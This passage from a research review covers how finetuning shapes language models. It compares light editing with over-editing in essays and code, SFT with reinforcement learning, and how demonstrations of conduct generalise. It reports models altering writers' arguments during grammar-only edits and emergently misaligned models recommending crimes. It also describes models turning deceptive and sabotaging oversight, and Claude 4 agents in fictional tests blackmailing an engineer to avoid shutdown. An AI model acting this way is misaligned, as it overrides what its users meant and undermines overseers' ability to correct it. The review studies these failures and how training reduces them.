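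In another experiment, Raheja and colleagues separated learning to edit from learning to follow instructions by replacing the training instructions with ones from randomly chosen tasks. On requests for more formal wording, the SARI score fell only from 55.1 to 52.6, but the share of outputs that were formal fell from 98.3% to 48.7%. The model learned what edits look like from the pairs of original and edited text alone, but it needed matching instructions to learn which edit to make.

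Language experts also compared CoEdIT with OpenAI's editing model on 50 requests, without knowing which output was which. They preferred CoEdIT's output for 64% of the requests and OpenAI's for 10%, and found neither acceptable for 22%. The gap was smaller on 30 requests that combined several kinds of edit, where they preferred a version of CoEdIT trained for such requests 38% of the time and OpenAI's model 34%.

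*XATU* (2023) points out that automatic scores mostly measure overlap with human revisions, so a good edit in different words can score badly. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lower than the editing model it replaced, but this could be because it rephrased more freely, not because its edits were worse.

CoEdIT's data also consists mostly of single sentences, and Raheja and colleagues excluded edits that add information or update facts. The demonstrations therefore show a model how to leave content alone, but not how to do the hardest part of editing, which is improving an essay without changing its argument.

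### What happens to a writer's argument

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in current chat models. They first asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Among those 55, 28 generated little or none of their text with the model, and 27 relied on it heavily.

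GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms among heavy users than among people who wrote alone, so if 30% of the essays written alone had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 51%. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

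The study is described as a randomised controlled trial, but participants chose how heavily to use the model. People without a firm opinion may be more likely to let a chatbot write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 with the 45 would avoid this problem. Heavy users also mostly had the model write for them, so the result provides little evidence about editing.

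Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars from a collection that Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues published in *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022). University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after getting feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

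The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance in embedding space, in many directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further, mostly in the same direction, and made them more alike. When asked for a general revision, the models also removed 40% to 60% of the pronouns, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

In one published example, GPT-5 mini was asked to correct only the grammar of a student's essay against self-driving cars. The student wrote that tests in several states were "proving" the cars more dangerous than their convenience was worth. In the model's version, the tests "suggest" that this "may" be so. The student concluded that the cars would generally do society more harm than good. The model limited this claim to "the near term" and added a recommendation to continue careful testing. None of these changes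 corrects a grammatical mistake. The essay still opposes the cars, but its author now seems less sure and in favour of more trials.

In another grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed a student's claim that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks into a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready for the cars, which no longer follows.

### How large the shift is for grammar edits

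These examples don't show how often such changes happen, and the averages for grammar edits are less alarming. Those averages depend heavily on whether the models also saw the expert's feedback, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. The average shift on one embedding scale was 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini without the feedback, and 0.033 and 0.042 with it. A model that is asked to correct grammar but also shown criticism of the argument has conflicting instructions. This probably happened in the GPT-5 mini example, because both the model and the student, when revising, added an explanation of what hackers could do to a car.

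The study also reports large shifts for "minimal" edits, but the prompt for these was to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. On a second embedding scale, again without feedback, this prompt moved essays about five times as far as the grammar prompt did for GPT-5 mini, and nine times as far for Gemini. None of the prompts included an instruction to leave everything else unchanged. For code, *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that explicitly instructing models to preserve the original reduced over-editing.

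Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of meaning because they respond to style and vocabulary. In one of the published samples, a student turned a hesitant discussion into a case against self-driving cars by adding a clear thesis and new reasons, while keeping most of the original sentences. That changes the argument more than softening "proving" to "suggest" does. Students are free to change their own arguments, but a model correcting their grammar shouldn't change them. Researchers would need to ask the students whether it had, which Abdulhai and colleagues couldn't do with essays from 2021.

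### Edits a writer can accept or reject

Comparing whole essays also hides the individual changes. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, studied edits to online arguments that were insulting, unclear or otherwise inappropriate. Human editors tended to preserve the meaning and to put changes that depend on each other into a single edit, while models scattered such changes across a sentence as separate edits. For example, if one edit turns "a driver" into "drivers" and another turns "is" into "are", a writer who accepts only the first introduces a grammatical error.

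The researchers counted an edit as human-like if it passed three automatic tests. The sentence had to keep roughly the same meaning, it had to remain fluent with only that edit applied, and the pattern of kept, deleted and added words had to resemble human editing. For meaning and pattern, they set the thresholds so that about 99% of edits in a large collection of human revisions would pass. They then trained models by reinforcement learning with different rewards:

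| Model | Human-like edits | Arguments made appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 34.7% | 32.9% |
| Alpaca, rewarded for appropriateness only | 11.4% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Llama, rewarded for appropriateness only | 31.6% | 89.8% |
| Llama, also rewarded for human-like edits | 66.9% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5, without further training | 61.8% | 61.8% |

When the reward depended only on the finished text, both models learned to produce more appropriate arguments but made fewer human-like edits. Adding a reward for the edits themselves led to more human-like edits, but most of the gain in appropriateness disappeared. Some of this conflict is unavoidable, because an argument that consists mainly of insults can't become polite through small changes.

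Ziegenbein and colleagues also ran their final model eleven times in a row, feeding each output back in as the next input. The share of appropriate arguments rose by 24 percentage points, but the texts drifted further from the originals. Human judges still ranked the eleventh version first in 82% of cases. A version of Alpaca that rewrote heavily usually ranked last, so the judges didn't simply prefer more change. But they judged overall quality, and they hadn't written the arguments. Preference training on such judgments could easily teach a model to improve a text at the expense of what its author meant.

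### Which stage of training is responsible

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their essays, that RLHF rewards text most people like but doesn't specifically reward preserving one user's meaning. They offer this only as a possibility, and their study can't test it because all the models they used had been through several kinds of training.

SFT could contribute too. Alpaca had no preference training, and only about a third of its edits were human-like. But it may have picked this up from its teacher, text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF. CoEdIT is evidence that SFT on narrow, mostly human edits can produce a careful editor, at least for single sentences. These results suggest that the content of the demonstrations matters more than SFT itself, but no study has directly compared data like Alpaca's with data like CoEdIT's.

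Comparisons with base models are rare because base models tend not to follow instructions, the reason *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) gives for leaving them out. Researchers have instead compared how models continue a human text. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes an earlier study in which base Llama models also imitated human writing better than their instruction-tuned versions.

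*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) points to a possible mechanism. It measured how much less probability models assign to human writing than to their own continuations. Instruction tuning widened this gap significantly in at least 18 of 22 comparisons. A model that assigns low probability to a writer's wording may be more likely to replace it, even when told only to correct the grammar. But none of these studies tested editing, and the tuned models in them had often also been through preference training.

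Researchers could test directly at which stage of training the unnecessary changes appear by comparing the models from Olmo 3's separate training stages. They could give each model the same essays and the same request to correct only the grammar, along with a few worked examples of light corrections so that the base model can do the task. Professional editors could mark which changes were necessary, and the essays' writers could say whether the edits had preserved their claims.

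Studying Olmo 3 would not isolate the effect of human demonstrations, because other models wrote most of its responses for supervised finetuning (SFT). Isolating that effect would require finetuning two copies of one base model on the same source texts and instructions, one with revisions by human editors and the other with revisions by a chat model. Both copies would then get the same preference training. If only the second copy over-edits after SFT, the chat model's revisions are the cause. If the first copy starts to over-edit only after preference training, the human demonstrations are not the cause.

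## Repairing code with small changes

Over-editing is easier to measure in code than in prose, because tests can check whether a repair works and software can count what else changed. Programmers have also written editing demonstrations for decades without meaning to. When they save a change to a shared project, they create a commit, which records the old code, the new code and a short message such as "Fix off-by-one error in date range". The message can serve as the instruction and the new code as the response.

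### Commits as demonstrations

For *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 4 terabytes of GitHub commits from 2016 or earlier, before language models wrote code. They kept only changes to a single file, then selected short ones whose messages began with a command such as "Fix" or "Remove". That left about 700,000 commits. Around a fifth of the Python commits were bug fixes.

OctoPack finetuned StarCoder, a base model for code with 16 billion parameters, on a mix of 5,000 Git commits and 8,587 conversations from Open Assistant. The resulting model, OctoCoder, was tested on 164 short functions, each with one bug added. The model was given each function and its tests. In Python, StarCoder repaired 8.7% of the functions in one attempt, OctoCoder repaired 30.4%, and GPT-4 repaired 47.0%. Averaged over six programming languages, finetuning raised the share of functions repaired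 from 13.4% to 27.0%.

Finetuning on the conversations alone, without the commits, produced about two thirds of this gain. That version scored 23.1% in Python, even though few of the conversations contained any code.

StarCoder could repair code even without finetuning. Its pretraining text had included commits in a fixed layout of old code, message and new code. When Muennighoff and colleagues put the buggy functions into that layout, the base model repaired 32.7% of them, slightly more than OctoCoder. As with the thousand examples in LIMA, finetuning mostly made an existing skill available through ordinary instructions. It did the same for explaining code. StarCoder had scored 0% because it responded to requests for an explanation with more code, and finetuning raised the score to 35.1%.

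Muennighoff and colleagues thought the commits had probably taught OctoCoder to make small, targeted changes. Their test can't confirm this, because a repair that rewrote the whole function counted as much as one that changed a single word. The commits also weren't all small repairs. The new version of a file averaged 78 words and the old one 59, so many of the commits must have added code. All four models in a breakdown by type of bug did worst when the repair required deleting something.

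A smaller model, SantaCoder, repaired 9.9% of the Python functions after finetuning to write only the changed lines, with their line numbers, compared with 3.8% when it had learned to write out the whole file. A model that writes only the changes has fewer chances to alter something by accident, but it can still make more changes than the repair needs.

### Four hundred bugs with a known repair

*When Models Edit Too Much* measures the size of repairs directly. The researchers used a program to put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short, working Python functions, for example by changing "<" to "<=" or shifting a list index by one. They kept a function only if the bugs made it fail its tests. Reversing the program's changes gives a known minimal repair for each function. Half of these repairs replace, add or remove a single token, and none affects more than two lines.

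The measure of over-editing starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a normalised distance d. If C is the program with the bug, G the known repair and M the model's repair, the excess edit distance is

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one of them is "<=" where it should be "<". The known repair replaces that token, so d(G, C) is 1/100, or 0.01. A model that makes the same repair has an excess of 0. If the model also adds a 25-token check for empty input, it has made 26 changes and its function is 125 tokens long, so d(M, C) is 26/125, or 0.208, and the excess is 0.198.

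Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, it had the smaller excess in 95% of cases. A large excess doesn't always mean over-editing, because some bugs have several good repairs. An annotator who checked 100 working repairs with a large excess found unnecessary changes in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternatives, and couldn't decide on the other four.

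One function had an off-by-one error that changing one line would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The new code checked the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. It passed the same five tests as the one-line repair, so the two would score the same on a benchmark that only runs tests. But a reviewer would have to read the 60 new lines and work out whether any of them changed what the function does. Some other models typically added only two lines on the same input.

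### Asking models to preserve the code

The instruction in the main test was to fix and complete the function. In a second version, the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Averaged over 50 model settings, this lowered the excess from 0.195 to 0.131. The share of working repairs rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, so the smaller edits didn't come at the cost of correctness. These are the results for some of the models from 2026, with reasoning switched on:

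| Model | Repairs that worked | Excess | Repairs that worked, asked to preserve | Excess, asked to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 | 93.0% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 | 87.8% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.14 | 87.7% | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.15 | 89.0% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 83.3% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.39 | 81.0% | 0.23 |

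The same request reduced GPT-5.5's excess by almost half, which means that much of its over-editing was a default rather than an inability to make small repairs. GPT-5.4 also produced more working repairs when asked to preserve the code, perhaps because its larger rewrites sometimes broke things. More specific requests can reduce the excess further. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, the excess was 0.123 with the ordinary instruction, 0.074 when asked to preserve the code, and 0.024 when limited to three changed lines.

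Neither reasoning nor larger size reliably solved the problem of over-editing. Reasoning made edits smaller for some models and larger for others. In one family of Qwen coding models, the version with 32 billion parameters over-edited more than the one with 14 billion.

Among 530 working repairs that changed far more code than necessary, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again in a different way. Both habits are useful when a programmer wants new code, and a model trained mostly on requests for new code could easily carry them over to repairs. The benchmark can't show that this is the cause, because the commercial models it tested had been through several undisclosed stages of training.

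### Requests from working programmers

Developers' requests are messier than bugs inserted by a program. For *EDIT-Bench*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected real requests through an extension for a popular code editor. Some users wrote only "fix this" with a few lines highlighted, while others pasted in an error message. The researchers wrote tests for 109 of these requests and translated the requests to get 540 problems in five human languages, so the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests.

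In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 64.8% of the problems and was the only one of 40 models above 60%. On average, models passed 52.2% of bug fixes, 44.6% of requests to make code faster and 39.6% of requests for a new feature. The instructions for harder problems were only about a fifth as long as average, so a model had to work out from the code what the user wanted. Telling models which lines the user had highlighted helped five of seven but made the other two worse.

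These scores are a year old, and newer models may do considerably better. The scores also don't measure over-editing, because the tests check only whether the edited program works. The models had to write out the entire file again, so they had many chances to change lines the user never mentioned. Chi and colleagues had also removed trivial and purely stylistic requests, for which an unnecessary rewrite would be most annoying.

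### Four ways to train for small repairs

The researchers behind *When Models Edit Too Much* also tried to train the habit of small repairs into a model. They used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct, which had already been finetuned to follow instructions, and 4,141 programs with inserted bugs. They compared four methods:

- **SFT on exact repairs:** The model learned to reproduce the original program, which reversed the inserted bugs and changed nothing else.
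- **SFT on selected model outputs:** The model wrote eight repairs for each program. The researchers kept those that passed the tests and trained on the three with the smallest edits, so a program did the selecting, not human raters.
- **DPO:** From the same kind of samples, the model learned to prefer the working repair with the smallest edit to the one with the largest.
- **Reinforcement learning:** The model wrote 16 repairs for each program and received a reward for each. A failed repair earned −0.2, and a working one earned 0.1 minus its excess.

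Under the last rule, a one-token repair with no excess earns 0.1. The repair with an unnecessary 25-token check earns 0.1 − 0.198, or about −0.1. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a failed one.

The researchers tested the trained models on bugs of the same types as in training and on 20 new types, such as swapping the functions for the smallest and largest value. They also used LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the model had scored 32.6% before this training:

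| Training | Worked, familiar bug types | Worked, new bug types | Excess, new bug types | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on exact repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| SFT on selected model outputs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

SFT on exact repairs gave by far the best result on familiar bugs and the worst on new ones, and the model's score on general programming fell by almost half. The tiny excess on new bugs is misleading because it counts only the repairs that worked. The model had apparently learned to look for particular kinds of bug and reverse them, which doesn't help with other kinds.

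In a second run, with exactly one bug in each program, the model repaired 74.5% of bugs of new types before this training, 39.0% after SFT on exact repairs and 75.3% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore hardly improved the model's ability to find bugs, but it cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.024. The habit of making small changes also carried over to real bugs in Java, where the excess fell by almost half and the share of working repairs barely changed (7.4% before and 7.0% after).

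SFT on selected outputs uses the same loss as SFT on exact repairs, but it preserved the model's ability to repair new types of bug, and the model's LiveCodeBench score fell less than half as much. This suggests that much of the damage from SFT on exact repairs was due to the source of the responses. The selected repairs were in the model's own style and as varied as its own attempts, while the exact repairs always reversed one of a short list of changes.

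None of this tests human demonstrations, because a program created the bugs and therefore the exact repairs. The comparison also covers only one small model, which other training had already changed. Programmers' commits contain many more kinds of change, so SFT on them might generalise much better.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Other researchers have found the same pattern outside code repair. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt explained the new rule. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on this test from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further SFT lowered it from 11.5% to 3.4%.

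The contrast was larger in a navigation task. The model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Before the comparison, it chose the correct step 80.8% of the time under the new rule. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, and SFT cut it to 1.3%, which suggests that the model kept giving compass directions regardless of the prompt. Chu and colleagues still needed some SFT first, because without it the model's output format was too unstable for reinforcement learning to work.

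Researchers call the loss of an old skill forgetting, which is different from failing under a new rule. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied forgetting by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, then testing it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, using either reinforcement learning or SFT, and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on the benchmarks. As the model improved on the new task, its benchmark scores dropped substantially with SFT but hardly changed with reinforcement learning.

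Their explanation is that reinforcement learning moves the model's probabilities less. The usual measure of such a move is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the probability of response y before training and π(y) its probability afterwards, one form of it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)), summed over all responses y.

Suppose a model is given a buggy program and writes repair A 30% of the time, the equally good repair B 10% of the time, and something that fails the other 60%. Reinforcement learning that rewards only success makes both repairs more likely in proportion to their starting probabilities, so the model might end up writing A 75% of the time and B 25%. Its divergence from the original model is then 0.92, using natural logarithms. If a demonstration contains repair B, SFT pushes the probability of B towards 100%, where the divergence is 2.30. Both resulting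 models always succeed, but SFT moves the model much further from the original because it also removes repair A, which the original model wrote more often than B.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning finds the successful solution with the smallest divergence from the starting model. In a small experiment with images, the divergence on the new task also predicted forgetting. A curve based on the opposite form, KL(π₀‖π), explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and one based on the form above explained 93%. For the language models, KL(π₀‖π) explained 71%. It is still unclear why moving further from the starting model on one task should damage unrelated skills.

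The training method seems to matter less than whose responses it uses. When Shenfeld and colleagues let the model sample its own answers throughout training and raised the probability of only the correct ones, it forgot about as little as with full reinforcement learning. When it was trained on both good and bad answers from other models, it forgot about as much as with SFT. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

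*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same advantage for a model's own responses across several tasks and model families. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for part of this advantage. In a simple model that mixes an old and a new behaviour, SFT on examples of only the new behaviour has its lowest loss when the old behaviour has disappeared completely.

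*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) found that, in classification tasks, fitting a teacher's style was enough to cause forgetting, even when every demonstration was correct. Human writers presumably differ from a model in style at least as much as another model does, so correct human demonstrations could cause forgetting too.

### How much depends on the SFT recipe

These losses can be large: in its own tests, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT lowered general-ability scores by 33.2 points on average. But such figures depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that earlier work greatly overstates forgetting from SFT because many comparisons used a fixed recipe or chose the learning rate that scored best on the new task. A lower rate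 can sometimes teach the new task about as well and cause less forgetting. This objection applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues, who varied their settings.

The demonstrations can also be improved. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, varied the instructions during training so that the model couldn't ignore them and repeat one learned rule. Adding worked reasoning helped with harder versions of the tasks. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning, and that some other studies stopped SFT after relatively few epochs.

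Another approach changes the loss. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.1 then counts a tenth as much as usual, so training pushes the model less towards unlikely wording. This improved results in maths and programming. The weighting could be a drawback when the demonstration is meant to teach an unlikely token, such as the "Le" that makes a base model translate instead of continuing in English.

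These objections matter for the code-repair comparison, which used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning. The right rate differs between methods, so this isn't necessarily unfair, but the researchers didn't search widely for the best settings. A lower rate might have preserved more of the model's general programming ability, but it is less likely to have fixed the failure on new types of bug, because the demonstrations would still have covered only familiar ones. Finetuning the same model on small human repairs, such as the bug fixes among OctoPack's commits, would show how much of that failure came from the narrow data.

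## How far demonstrations of good and bad conduct generalise

SFT on exact code repairs taught a small model little more than how to undo familiar kinds of bug. Demonstrations of conduct can have much wider effects. In 2021, 80 written answers changed how GPT-3 responded to questions about health, race and relationships. In 2025, a few thousand examples of insecure code led GPT-4o to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Yet ten thousand examples of an AI turning down a chance to misbehave hardly changed what a Claude model did in similar situations.

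### Eighty answers about values

For *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) at OpenAI picked eight sensitive topics and wrote a position on each. On human characteristics, for example, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Only ten questions targeted topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful, while the other 70 covered broad subjects such as San Francisco's housing shortage.

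They finetuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on these answers for two epochs. As a control, they finetuned the same models on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. Each model then answered 40 test questions three times. Evaluators who didn't know which model had written an answer rated how well it matched the chosen position, from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for the largest model:

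| Topic | GPT-3 | After finetuning on the 80 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Physical and mental health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a training question, so the model had generalised. Ratings rose with model size, perhaps because the model was drawing on pretraining text that already expressed similar attitudes, as Solaiman and Dennison suspected. The topics covered in training still seem to have mattered. Three of the five training examples they published are about beauty, likeability or behaviour, the topics with the largest gains, while none is about terrorism or sex, which had the smallest.

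An automatic toxicity score gave the same ranking for the largest model. The original GPT-3 scored worst, the version trained on the 80 answers scored best, and the control scored in between. Scores on 18 tests of arithmetic, language and trivia changed by at most about two points.

The control is weaker than it looks because its passages weren't answers to questions. LIMA later showed that a small number of demonstrations can teach a base model to answer properly, whatever values they express. When asked how to treat cancer, GPT-3 produced a rambling answer about diet and how little doctors know about nutrition. The finetuned model's answer recommended seeing a doctor and listed the usual treatments. Some of that improvement is probably a change from the style of a web forum to that of an encyclopedia. Solaiman and Dennison had also chosen the number of examples by tracking punctuation,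 length and whether the model answered the question, none of which measures values. A better control, similar to one they suggest, would pair the same 80 questions with answers that take the opposite positions.

Results were also less consistent outside the question-and-answer format. The researchers had the models complete phrases such as "Muslims are" and recorded the most common descriptive word. They found the words more neutral overall after finetuning. But for Muslims, the word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual" in the largest model and to "Terrorism" in the smallest. One word per model is a crude measure, but these results hardly suggest a consistent change in how the models described Muslims.

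Solaiman and Dennison chose the positions themselves, from what they call a US perspective, with US and international human rights law as a guide. The evaluators, 74% of whom were white, only judged whether answers matched these positions, so a high rating shows that the model adopted the positions, not that they were good ones. Solaiman and Dennison noticed that an answer about when to propose marriage could contradict non-Western customs, and wrote that no single entity should decide how models behave everywhere. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) adds that the values of the engineers, writers and evaluators all deserve scrutiny. InstructGPT's labelers influenced that model through thousands of ordinary answers, so their values are harder to trace and dispute than eight written positions.

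### Insecure code and malicious answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a response that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to many unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, unlike a model that does whatever it is told.

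The measured size of the effect depends on the test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on a general alignment benchmark, 19.5 on TruthfulQA and 23.1 on a test of deception. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that finetuning on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on eight of the original open-ended questions.

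The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it then wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model finetuned on wrong advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

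Finetuning on wrong answers from any of the fields produced broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more than obviously wrong ones. Finetuning on correct answers or secure code produced none, which rules out finetuning itself and the subject matter as the cause. In mixed data sets of the same size, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code responses were bad.

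Models wrote all of these responses, so the results are only indirect evidence about human demonstrations. In preliminary tests with harmless human-written data, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned after five to ten training steps, but also slightly incoherent. They don't explain why. One possibility is that training on text unlike a model's usual responses weakens its trained behaviour as an assistant, whatever the text is about.

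### A change of character

The leading explanation is that a base model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and finetuning changes which one it plays. Suppose that before finetuning, a model gives the character of a careful programmer a probability of 98.9%, a careless one 1% and a malicious one 0.1%. These characters would write insecure code without being asked 1%, 30% and 90% of the time respectively. If the model updated by Bayes' rule, four examples of insecure code would raise the probability of the malicious character to 89%. That character also has opinions about money and power, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

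On this account, the user's request matters. If the user had asked for insecure code for a security lesson, all three characters would have supplied it, so the examples would provide little evidence about which one was writing.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. It produced 2.1 million. They selected features that became more active after finetuning on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened them one at a time. The most influential, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotes from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. It also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the misalignment test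 detected nothing.

Researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, without showing it examples of such answers. It too became misaligned, so the cause can't just be a hidden trait copied from the text of the demonstrations. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or another character that wasn't ChatGPT.

A single villainous persona doesn't explain all the changes in behaviour. Several of the ten most influential features were related to sarcasm, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice. Models trained to cheat on real programming tasks showed no misalignment on the main test, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

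*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also cites an earlier study that found that insecure code had no effect on a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. In its own tests, the models that were best aligned at the start worsened the most. The paper suggests that finetuning disrupts a single internal direction that the models' good behaviour depends on. If so, the training damages an existing character and need not bring out a new one. But OpenAI's version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned after SFT as the ordinary version, although it presumably had less good behaviour to damage.

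The model's starting point matters on either account. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varied a lot between questions. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow finetuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

The misalignment is surprisingly easy to reverse, at least on the usual tests. Wang and colleagues finetuned their misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Finetuning it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. It had apparently stopped giving malicious answers without unlearning its habit of writing insecure code.

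*Conditional misalignment* (2026) finetuned models on mixtures of insecure code and examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. Whatever the mixture, the models seemed aligned on standard questions, but they gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task, and did so more often when the training data had contained more insecure code. Finetuning can evidently give a model a character that appears only in certain contexts, so testing only ordinary chat may miss it.

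### Advice about dilemmas and practice on dilemmas

In fictional tests, Claude 4 models working as autonomous agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. Anthropic had never meant to train such behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute it mainly to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chat. They think that in unfamiliar situations the models drew on what they had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories.

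The researchers first tried to reduce the misbehaviour by training on similar cases. Claude generated scenarios that gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI didn't take the unethical route and finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Surprisingly, this only reduced misbehaviour on the tests from 22% to 15%.

In a second version, they added instructions while Claude was writing its responses, for example to think carefully about honesty and its role in the world, and deleted these instructions before training. Claude still turned down the unethical option in every transcript, but now it more often explained why. A third data set left out such scenarios altogether. In it, a user faces a dilemma and asks Claude for advice. These are the results, averaged over the three kinds of test:

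| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as 28 times as many practice examples with reasons. The model trained on them also did best overall on an automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour. Direct practice didn't reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on practice scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways, so this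 comparison is only suggestive.

In one of the advice examples, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a number, explains why the operators first need to understand an earlier outage, and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse. The answer shows how to weigh speed against human control, which is also relevant to an AI deciding whether to resist being shut down.

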